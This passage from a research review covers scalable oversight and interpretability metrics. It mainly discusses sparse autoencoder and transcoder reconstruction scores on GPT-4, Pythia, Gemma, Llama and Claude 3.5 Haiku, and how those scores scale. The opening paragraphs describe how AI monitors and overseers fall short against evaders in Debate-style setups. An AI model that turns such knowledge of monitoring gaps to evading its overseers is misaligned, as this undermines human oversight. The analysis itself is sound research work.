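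Wang's comparisons are evidence against treating the gap as the only variable, but they fit the Elo model reasonably well because it allows the overseer's and evader's slopes to differ. When the overseer's line is steep and the evader's is nearly flat, as in Debate, the overseer's own ability determines the outcome of most games.

General ability may not be the best predictor of an overseer's skill either. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine AI monitors and detected no link between their capability and how far they fell short of the best possible score. Telling the monitors what to check closed 61% of the shortfall.

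Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, fixes a safety target and asks how much effort is needed to reach it as models grow, whereas Engels and colleagues ask how success changes as the gap grows. If effort is proportional to N^α, where N is model size, an α below 1 means that effort grows more slowly than the model. Canale found no earlier direct measurement of this relationship.

In a reanalysis of public data on text classifiers, the exponent α was 0.60 for the computing power needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate, so a classifier ten times larger needed about four times as much. A pilot on Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters gave −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated attitudes, and was inconclusive for sycophancy. Because the target is fixed, these figures can't hide a growing shortfall as a recovered fraction can. But the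 experiments had no overseer that fell behind, and the exponents seemed to rise towards 1 among the larger models.

Evidence from real use would be the best check on any of these curves, but there may be none yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using such oversight protocols in production.

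## Sparse autoencoders on GPT-4

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internals directly, which could one day let people check a model without judging its output. The recovered fractions they report compare a damaged copy of a model with an intact one, and involve no supervisor.

In June 2024, OpenAI published two scores for the same reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4. The reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the model's performance by one measure, but only matched a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute by the other.

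### Encoder, top-k selection and decoder

A language model passes each token (a word or part of one) through a stack of layers. Each layer reads and adds to a long list of numbers for that token, called the residual stream. These numbers, called activations, carry everything the later layers receive about the text. They are hard to interpret because the model seems to spread many concepts over the same numbers.

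A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. The version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* works in three steps:

1. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset b from the activations x and computes a score for every feature in the dictionary.
2. Top-k selection keeps the k highest scores and sets all the others to zero.
3. The decoder has a direction for each feature. It multiplies each surviving score by its feature's direction, adds up the results and puts the offset back.

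In symbols, with x̂ as the reconstruction:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Suppose a dictionary has four features, k is 2, and the encoder's scores are 3.0, 0.2, 1.5 and −1.0. The second and fourth scores become zero, so the reconstruction is 3.0 times the first direction plus 1.5 times the third, plus the offset. Real dictionaries have thousands or millions of features, with perhaps 32 active on any one token.

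Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. After training, they look at the passages where a feature is active and try to work out what those passages have in common. One GPT-4 feature was active on phrases about things being flawed, but many others followed no clear pattern.

OpenAI trained its largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. The activations came from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. About 7% of the features were dead, meaning they had stopped activating.

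### Splicing reconstructions into the model

A reconstruction can be close to the original activations and still miss something the model needs. To test for this, researchers replace the original activations with the reconstruction while the model runs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure, with three runs over the same 1,000 short texts. The first run leaves the model unchanged. The second replaces the activations at one layer with zeros, and the third replaces them with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The later layers then use the replaced activations as input.

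The researchers measure the model's next-token prediction loss in each run. The fraction of loss recovered is 0% for the run with zeros and 100% for the untouched run. GPT-4's 98.2% means that replacing the activations with their reconstructions increased the loss by only 1.8% as much as replacing them with zeros.

Replacing the residual stream with zeros sets a low bar, because later layers receive the output of earlier ones only through that stream. Without it, the model has to predict the next token with no information about the text. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that zeros are also far from anything the later layers normally receive, which makes what was deleted seem more important than it is.

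Some papers, such as *SharedSAE* (2026), use the average activation as the floor instead. This avoids some of the artificial damage, but the average is the same for every token, so it still carries no information about the text. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's open collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, notes that replacing the residual stream with its average raises the loss far more than doing the same to the output of a single layer. Using the average as the floor therefore narrows the gap but probably still leaves it wide.

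Scores therefore cluster near the top of the scale. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists fractions of 0.956 to 0.970 for several autoencoders, including some on a model with 160 million parameters. The same autoencoders scored from 0.74 to 0.97 on a test of whether specific features displace more general ones. The 98.2% does not show that GPT-4 is easier to reconstruct than a tiny model.

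### From a loss to a share of training compute

OpenAI's researchers preferred the compute-equivalent fraction, which comes from a scaling curve:

1. Train a series of models of the same kind with increasing amounts of compute, and fit a curve of loss against compute.
2. Splice the reconstructions into the largest model and measure its loss.
3. Find the point on the curve with that loss, and read off the compute.
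4. Divide by the compute that went into the largest model.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports that GPT-4 with the 16-million-feature autoencoder performed as well as a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute", or about 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

An invented curve shows how this is consistent with the 98.2% figure. It sets the loss at 1.7 + 0.3 × C^(−0.1), where C is compute as a share of the full model's. The intact model then has a loss of 2.00, and a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.08. If deleting the activations raises the loss to 6.32, the 0.08 difference is 1.8% of the gap between 2.00 and 6.32, which leaves 98.2%. The table gives other values on the same curve.

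| Fraction of loss recovered | Loss added by splicing | Compute-equivalent fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.432 | 0.01% |
| 96.4% | 0.155 | 1.5% |
| 98.2% | 0.078 | 10% |
| 99.1% | 0.039 | 30% |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 87% |

Nearly all the differences that matter are in the last few percentage points. On this curve, an improvement from 98.2% to 99.1% triples the compute-equivalent fraction.

The compute-equivalent fraction seems to me the fairer of the two for a frontier model, because nobody would want to use the model with its activations deleted, but someone might use a smaller model trained with less compute.

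But this measure depends on the shape of the scaling curve, and it compares only average loss, so a spliced model might fail on quite different things from a smaller model with the same average loss. OpenAI ran all of these experiments on passages of just 64 tokens, which its researchers thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

Neither measure shows how much of GPT-4 people understand. Both count performance that depends on features nobody can interpret.

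### The joint scaling law

OpenAI also measured how reconstruction error changes with the size of the dictionary. The normalised error, which other researchers call the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. Subtracting it from 1 gives another recovered fraction, with the average activation as the floor and a perfect reconstruction as the ceiling.

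When only the dictionary's size varied, lower reconstruction error went with lower added loss in a regular way, so the error is a reasonable guide to the damage from splicing. For autoencoders on GPT-4 that had trained until they stopped improving, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fits the normalised error with n features, k of them active, as:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

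The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n at all, so it acts as a floor on the error. At k = 32 the formula reduces to:

L ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.199

The values below are calculations from this fit, not measurements.

| Features | Error that more features could remove | Total normalised error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.220 | 0.42 | 58% |
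| 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.051 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 trillion | 0.017 | 0.22 | 78% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 80% |

Halving the removable error takes about 71 times as many features. Larger dictionaries also need more training data, roughly in proportion to n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the number of features. Going from 131,000 features to 16.8 million raises the variance explained from 58% to 70%, but would take about 23 times as many tokens. If the compute per token is proportional to the number of features, total training compute would rise about 3,000-fold.

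The row for 16.8 million features is an extrapolation, because OpenAI couldn't afford to train its 16-million-feature autoencoder to convergence and left it out of the fit. The rows below it are more speculative. OpenAI wrote that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features, but the fit implies that even a trillion, with 32 active at a time, would leave more than a fifth of the variance unexplained.

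### How firm the floor is

OpenAI's researchers did not expect a floor, because in principle an autoencoder with unlimited features could assign a separate feature to every possible set of activations and reproduce them all perfectly with k = 1. Such an autoencoder would be useless, since a feature for each case explains nothing. However, the law fitted much worse without a floor.

Their tentative explanation is that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, some of them perhaps close to pure noise. They tested the extreme case by training autoencoders on random numbers. Error fell with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.26 on activations of the same size from GPT-2 small. Halving the error takes 14 times as many features at 0.26 and over 30 million times as many at 0.04, so on any realistic chart the error on random numbers would appear to level off.

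The floor's existence is more certain than its value of 0.20. A second fit in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, of error against the autoencoder's training compute, has a floor of only 0.09. Sparsity can't account for the difference, since the joint law still gives a floor of 0.16 at k = 512, the highest k in that experiment. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) found a floor slightly above 0.20 on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, where the fit at k = 32 levels off with 24% of the variance unexplained. The best autoencoder in that series, with 128,000 features, left 28% unexplained.

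Keeping more features active lowers the floor, but slowly. By the joint law, raising k from 32 to 512 lowers it from 0.20 to 0.16. OpenAI also found that with more features active, simple explanations based on patterns in the text fit the features less well.

### Larger subject models

To test the effect of subject model size, OpenAI trained autoencoders on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture, from about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute up to GPT-4 itself. With k fixed at 32, larger subject models needed more features to reach the same error. The scaling exponent was also worse, so each increase in the number of features removed a smaller share of the error. The trend is similar in the Qwen3 family, where 32,000 features explain 80% of the variance on Qwen3-1.7B and 74% on Qwen3-8B.

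A slightly more difficult subject model needs a much larger dictionary. With GPT-4's exponent of 0.163, a model whose removable error is 10% higher needs 80% more features to make up for it, and even more if its exponent is also lower.

Fixing k at 32 may exaggerate the trend. Larger models usually have more numbers in their residual stream, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct more numbers from the same 32 active features. Allowing more active features for a larger model might let the autoencoder reconstruct its activations more accurately, but would make the result somewhat harder to read.

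### Why some layers are harder than others

The joint law comes from a single layer of GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted similar laws to every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 68 layers in all, using 844 autoencoders from Gemma Scope. At k = 50, the exponent was high near the input, dropped in the middle layers, peaked about five sixths of the way through, and dropped again at the end.

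OpenAI chose that same depth for GPT-4 because it expected the layer to contain many features without being too specialised for predicting the next token. GPT-4's exponent there is 0.181 at k = 50, within about 0.03 of Gemma's. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma at other depths, its published law comes from a relatively favourable layer, and extra features would help less in the middle of the network.

Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences to the shape of the activations. A layer's activations are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, but they lie near a surface with far fewer. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions along it, and its curvature is how quickly it bends away from a plane. An autoencoder adds up k straight directions, so it approximates a curved surface with flat pieces and misses some of the curvature.

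One measure of curvature accounted for 98% of the variation in the exponent between layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Curvature also changes with depth, so the two could have matched only because both vary with depth. Zaher and colleagues checked this by predicting the exponent in blocks of consecutive layers that they had left out of the fit. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted it better than any formula based on depth alone.

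Most layers had autoencoders of only two sizes, too few to tell a slow decline in error from an approaching floor, but three layers in each model had more. In both models, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. Across the three layers of the 2B model, the exponent fell from 0.23 to 0.12 in fits without a floor, but stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 in fits with one. The three layers therefore differed in how much error would remain, while the removable error shrank at almost the same rate in each.

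Six layers is a small sample, and curvature and intrinsic dimension tend to rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary the two separately. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. Autoencoders reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

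They also argue that, for small k, curvature leaves an error that even unlimited features can't remove. An autoencoder would need about d + d(d + 1)/2 active features to follow the curve of a d-dimensional surface, which is 135 when d is 15, far above the usual k. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's point that a feature for every possible activation would reconstruct everything. In their conclusion, they claim only that extra features reduce this error slowly at the sizes anyone can train. The largest Gemma autoencoders also had only about a quarter of the training data they probably needed, which could make some of the floors look higher than they are.

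The layers with the highest reconstruction error aren't always the ones where splicing does the most harm. In GPT-2 small, the error fell in the last two layers, but the damage to the model's predictions kept growing.

### Fixed, proportional and faster-growing dictionaries

OpenAI's experiment on the GPT-4 family shows that, at least for k = 32, the share of variance explained falls as subject models grow if the number of features stays fixed.

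If the number of features grows in proportion to the model, the share of the gap closed could rise or fall. With an exponent of 0.163, ten times as many features remove 31% of the removable error. That keeps the share from falling only if a model ten times larger has at most 45% more removable error at the same number of features. With an exponent of 0.12, the limit is 32%. Because the exponent shrinks as models grow, adding features in proportion to model size may be enough at one size but not at the next.

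A budget that grows faster than the model can hold the share steady or raise it, but the compute needed climbs quickly. If the larger model's removable error were 60% higher, a tenfold increase in model size would require 18 times as many features and roughly 120 times as much compute to train the autoencoder. The share also can't rise past the limit set by the floor, about 80% for GPT-4 at k = 32. Whether that limit falls for larger models may depend on whether their activations are more curved, and the two Gemma models are too few to settle that.

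The compute-equivalent fraction could fall as models grow even if the fraction of loss recovered stayed at 98.2%. On the invented curve above, a model with 100 times the compute has an intact loss of 1.89. If deletion still raises the loss to 6.32, an autoencoder that recovers 98.2% of the gap leaves the loss 0.080 above the intact loss, almost the same increase as before. But the compute-equivalent fraction falls from 10% to 3%, because lowering the loss by the same amount takes far more compute at that scale. To keep it at 10%, the autoencoder would have to recover 98.9% of the gap.

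## Reconstruction scores across open models and whole-network replacements

OpenAI found that larger models in GPT-4's family were harder to reconstruct, but outside researchers can't rerun those experiments. They can make the same kind of comparison with open models. These comparisons have also revealed a flaw in the usual score, which can improve as models grow even though the reconstruction of most of their information gets worse.

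### How one direction can dominate the score

The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the same normalised error that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4. An FVU of 0% is a perfect reconstruction, and 100% is no better than always predicting the average activation. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and FVU weights each direction by its share of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the language models studied. The cause is a few enormous values, called massive activations, which appear in the same few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. Early layers write these values, and later attention heads attend by default to the tokens that carry them.

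Autoencoders rebuild this main direction almost perfectly. If w₁ is its share of the variance, the overall score splits into two parts:

total FVU = w₁ × (FVU along the main direction) + (1 − w₁) × (content FVU)

Content FVU is the unexplained share of the variance in all the other directions. The first term is close to zero, which leaves:

content FVU ≈ total FVU / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the main direction accounts for 99.888% of the variance, leaving 0.112% for everything else. An autoencoder with a total FVU of 0.037% explains 99.96% of the variance, but its content FVU is 33% (0.037 divided by 0.112), meaning it misses a third of the variance outside the main direction.

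Content FVU leaves out a direction that Llama-3.1-8B needs, but in that model the direction carries almost no information about the text. Deleting it raises the prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61, but when Delisle and Tan instead set it to its average value for each token position, the loss was 2.60 again. Qwen-2.5-7B is an exception. Its loss rises from 2.58 to 8.44 with the direction deleted and is still 4.44 with the positional averages, so content FVU leaves out something useful there.

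Total FVU also depends on the length of the test passages, because massive activations cluster near the start of a text. For one public autoencoder on Pythia-160M, total FVU was 2.4% on passages of 128 tokens and 11.9% on passages of about 2,000. Content FVU changed little, from 19.4% to 17.8%. A researcher testing two models on passages of different lengths could mistake this effect for a difference between the models.

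### Matched autoencoders on Pythia, Gemma and Llama

Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders with the same recipe on several open models. Each autoencoder reads a middle layer, keeps 64 features active per token and has four times as many features as the layer's activations have dimensions. The last column of the table is the increase in prediction loss when the reconstructions replace the original activations.

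| Model | Features | Variance on main direction | Total FVU | Content FVU | Loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 82% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 93% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 96% | 0.9% | 22.7% | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 96% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | 78% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 69% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |
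| Llama-3.1-8B | 16,384 | 97% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 0.089 |

In the Pythia family, the correction reverses the comparison between the smallest and largest models. By total FVU, the variance explained rises slightly, from 98.0% to 98.7%. Outside the main direction, it falls with each increase in model size, from 89% to 72%.

Gemma shows the opposite distortion. Total FVU rises by two points between the 2B and 9B models, mostly because the main direction holds less of the larger model's variance and so hides less of the error. Content FVU rises by only 0.9 points, which is more than the variation between training runs, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. The paper gives FVU for only the 8B Llama model, so there is no trend to report for Llama.

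The Pythia result fits what OpenAI saw in GPT-4's family, where the variance explained fell with model size when the number of features stayed fixed. Here the number of features grew, but only 8-fold from Pythia-70M to Pythia-6.9B, while the number of parameters grew about 100-fold. The number of active features stayed at 64 while the number of coordinates to reconstruct rose from 512 to 4,096. All the autoencoders also trained for the same number of steps, which may have left the larger ones further from their best performance.

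Using more features, or more active features, would presumably reduce the error. On GPT-2, doubling the number of features cut content FVU from 14.9% to 13.1%, and doubling the number of active features cut it to 11.3%. If doubling the number of features reduced FVU at the same rate on Pythia-6.9B, matching the smallest model's score would take about seven further doublings, or well over 100 times as many features. The largest model would then need roughly 1,000 times as many features as the smallest, although it has 100 times as many parameters. This is a rough extrapolation from one small model, and it ignores any floor on the error.

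The massive activations also use up the autoencoders' capacity. On the tokens where they occur, the autoencoders for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active features on the main direction. Delisle and Tan therefore removed this direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. Content FVU fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by at most 5% in the other models. Even with this fix, Pythia's content FVU rises from 11% to 28%, so wasted capacity doesn't explain the trend.

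### Autoencoders that others have released

*Gemma Scope* provides a second comparison between the 2B and 9B models, using autoencoders that Google trained on billions of tokens. Delisle and Tan measured total and content FVU for some of them. The table compares autoencoders with about 16,000 features at three depths. In every row, the 9B autoencoder has more active features, which should give it an advantage.

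| Depth | Active features, 2B and 9B | Total FVU, 2B and 9B | Content FVU, 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 38, 58 | 22.6%, 26.4% | 23.8%, 27.4% |
| Middle | 82, 127 | 20.6%, 18.1% | 25.7%, 28.2% |
| Late | 38, 61 | 29.0%, 29.4% | 30.1%, 30.8% |

Content FVU is higher on the larger model at all three depths. At the middle depth, total FVU gives the opposite answer.

The main direction hides more of the error in the 9B model in this comparison, but it hid more in the 2B model in the previous one. One difference is that Google's autoencoders skip the special token at the start of each text, where Gemma's massive activations are concentrated. Without special tokens, the main direction's share of the variance in Gemma-2-2B drops from 77% to 15%. A correction calculated for one set of tokens therefore doesn't apply to another.

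A larger dictionary closes the gap in scores between the 2B and 9B models. At the middle depth, an autoencoder on the 9B model with 128,000 features, 58 of them active, has a content FVU of 27.2%. The two 16,000-feature autoencoders on the 2B model score 30.5% with 42 active features and 25.7% with 82, so one with 58 would probably score about 28%. Roughly eight times as many features therefore gave about the same score on a model 4.5 times larger. At the other two depths, the same increase more than closed the gap.

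Delisle and Tan tested Google's newer collection, *Gemma Scope 2*, only on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, so it can't yet extend this comparison. At that model's middle layer, an autoencoder with about 64,000 features, 60 of them active, has a total FVU of 11.3% and a content FVU of 24.8%.

The most extreme case is Qwen Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models. Its developers left extreme activations out of the training data, so the autoencoders never learned to reconstruct them. At an early layer of Qwen3-8B, one autoencoder has a total FVU of 102%, slightly worse than predicting the average. Excluding the 0.8% of activations with the largest values lowers its FVU to 24%, which is a fairer measure for ordinary tokens.

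### Added loss can move the other way

FVU measures errors in the activations rather than their effect on the model's predictions. *Gemma Scope* found that FVU was about the same whether autoencoders rebuilt the residual stream or the output of a single layer component, but errors in the residual stream raised the loss more. The paper used added loss, which also needs no floor, as its main measure.

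Added loss doesn't follow content FVU in the matched experiments either. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B, content FVU doubles while added loss falls by more than a third. At 6.9B, added loss more than doubles. Between the two Gemma models, content FVU rises slightly and added loss falls slightly. These losses come from one autoencoder per model, so the small Gemma difference could be due to chance.

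Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 2.97 when intact and 3.20 when reconstructions replace a single layer's activations. The intact Pythia-1.4B, with a fifth of the parameters, has a loss of 3.19, so the replacement erased the larger model's entire advantage. Gemma-2-9B did much better and kept about 64% of its advantage over Gemma-2-2B.

The fraction of loss recovered would show almost none of this. If deleting the activations left a model guessing evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary, the four Pythia models would score 97.2%, 97.7%, 98.6% and 97.0% in order of size, and the two Gemma models 99.1% and 99.2%. Pythia-6.9B would have recovered 97% of the loss while performing like a much smaller model.

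A good reconstruction isn't necessarily a useful one, either. *SAEBench* compared seven autoencoder designs, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries of different sizes. These were slightly worse than other designs at reconstruction but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features, and this advantage grew with dictionary size.

### Replacing every feed-forward layer

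Each score so far has come from replacing the activations at one point in the network. Understanding how a model reaches an answer requires following its computation through many layers, so the replacements at those layers have to work when used together.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic attempted this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A transcoder is a network of sparse features that imitates a feed-forward part. It reads the same input and is trained to predict the feed-forward part's output, whereas an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its own input.

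In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. Its prediction for layer ℓ is a sum over the features from all layers up to that point:

ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a₁ + W_(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here a₁ is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and W_(1→ℓ) turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. This suits models that repeat the same step in many layers, since one feature can represent all the repetitions.

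The researchers then replaced every feed-forward output with the transcoder's prediction and ran the model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and gave the same most likely next token as the original model in 50% of cases. The match rate rose with the number of features and was higher than for transcoders that work on each layer separately.

The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher. But the attention parts stayed in place, so the features did not have to reproduce the whole network.

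Anthropic also trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model with greater capabilities. These are the reconstruction scores for the largest transcoder on each model:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Normalised error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

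Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the 18-layer model's, and nearly three times as many active, but still left almost twice the error. This is consistent with the Pythia result. The comparison is rough because only Haiku had been fine-tuned and the two transcoders were trained on different kinds of data. Massive activations, which feed-forward layers produce, might also affect these scores.

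Training a cross-layer transcoder takes much more compute for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, while one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours. That is about 18 times the compute for a model 4.5 times larger, and the reconstruction score might still fall.

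### Why errors compound

During training, the transcoder's features at each layer receive the original model's activations, but in the replacement model they receive activations that earlier replacements have already distorted. Errors can therefore accumulate, and later features must respond to inputs unlike any they were trained on.

If replacing each of the 18-layer model's 17 feed-forward parts independently had a 4% chance of changing the top prediction, replacing all 17 would leave it unchanged 50% of the time (0.96^17). With 34 parts, that rate would fall to 25%, and keeping it at 50% would require cutting the chance of a change at each part to 2%. The whole-network score could therefore fall as models get deeper even if the single-layer score stays constant. Real errors aren't independent, and some may cancel out, so the actual decline could be slower or faster.

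The same effect appears when researchers trace an answer back through the features. On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder accounted for 80% of the important inputs to each step, and separate transcoders for each layer accounted for 78%. But researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the answer all the way back to the prompt with the cross-layer transcoder, and only 37% with the separate ones. Paths through a cross-layer transcoder tend to be shorter, which leaves fewer places for errors to enter.

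To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each reconstruction back in as a constant and freeze the attention patterns. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model. This match doesn't measure how much the features explain, because the constants make up for whatever the features miss.

A more demanding test is to disturb one layer and check whether the original model and its replacement react the same way. One layer later, the changes were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but did somewhat worse on this test, especially at predicting the size of the changes. Adding features can thus raise the reconstruction score without making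 the replacement work more like the original.

### Decomposing the weights

Another approach breaks up the model's own weights instead of training new features to imitate its layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the 24 weight matrices of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into thousands of simple pieces that approximately add up to the originals. Unlike Anthropic's transcoders, the pieces cover attention as well as the feed-forward parts.

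Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. Training then removes the others, wholly or partly, in many combinations and penalises any change in the model's output. Some combinations are random, and an adversarial search picks others to change the output as much as possible. This is meant to prevent pieces from seeming unnecessary only because their effects cancel when they are removed together.

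About 10,000 pieces remained in use after training, and the model needed about 205 of them for an average token. Bushnaq and colleagues scored the result by "pretraining compute recovered", the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
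| All pieces with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

They compare their range of 8% to 27% with the 10% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. This appears to favour the new method, because it replaces all the model's weight matrices except those that convert tokens to and from activations, while OpenAI's autoencoder replaced activations at one layer.

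But Bushnaq and colleagues caution that such comparisons assume both models used their training compute with similar efficiency. If one model trained for much longer than was efficient for its size, its loss was hardly falling by the end, so even a slight increase in loss would correspond to a large reduction in compute. The score can be sensitive in the small model too, where using all the pieces raises the loss by only about 0.01, but this is equivalent to an 18% reduction in compute.

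The two compute scores also come from different curves. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with a series of separately trained models, while the score here uses earlier stages of one model's training. A model stopped partway through a long run is usually worse than one whose training was planned for that amount of compute. The original model would therefore take longer to reach any given loss, which probably makes the percentages here higher than they would be on OpenAI's curve.

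A fairer comparison tests different methods on the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward parts at once with either their pieces or transcoders. At equal sparsity, by any of three definitions, the pieces added less loss than both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. However, the pieces were trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer. When all the methods were trained on the same objectives, the pieces no longer had a clear lead, though they still held up better when the test differed from the training objective.

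Much of the original lead may therefore have come from the training objective. Unlike layer-by-layer training, training on the final output penalises errors that build up across layers. The same method might help transcoders on larger models, though it gives them more freedom to reach the right output through a different computation from the original model's.

The decomposition holds up less well under stronger tests. The divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search for the most damaging removals and 25 after 160 steps, even though the search could remove only pieces that were supposedly unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, but a score based on random removals misses some of the ways the decomposition can fail. Only one model has been decomposed, so it is unknown whether the compute recovered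 or the 205 pieces per token would stay about the same in a larger one.
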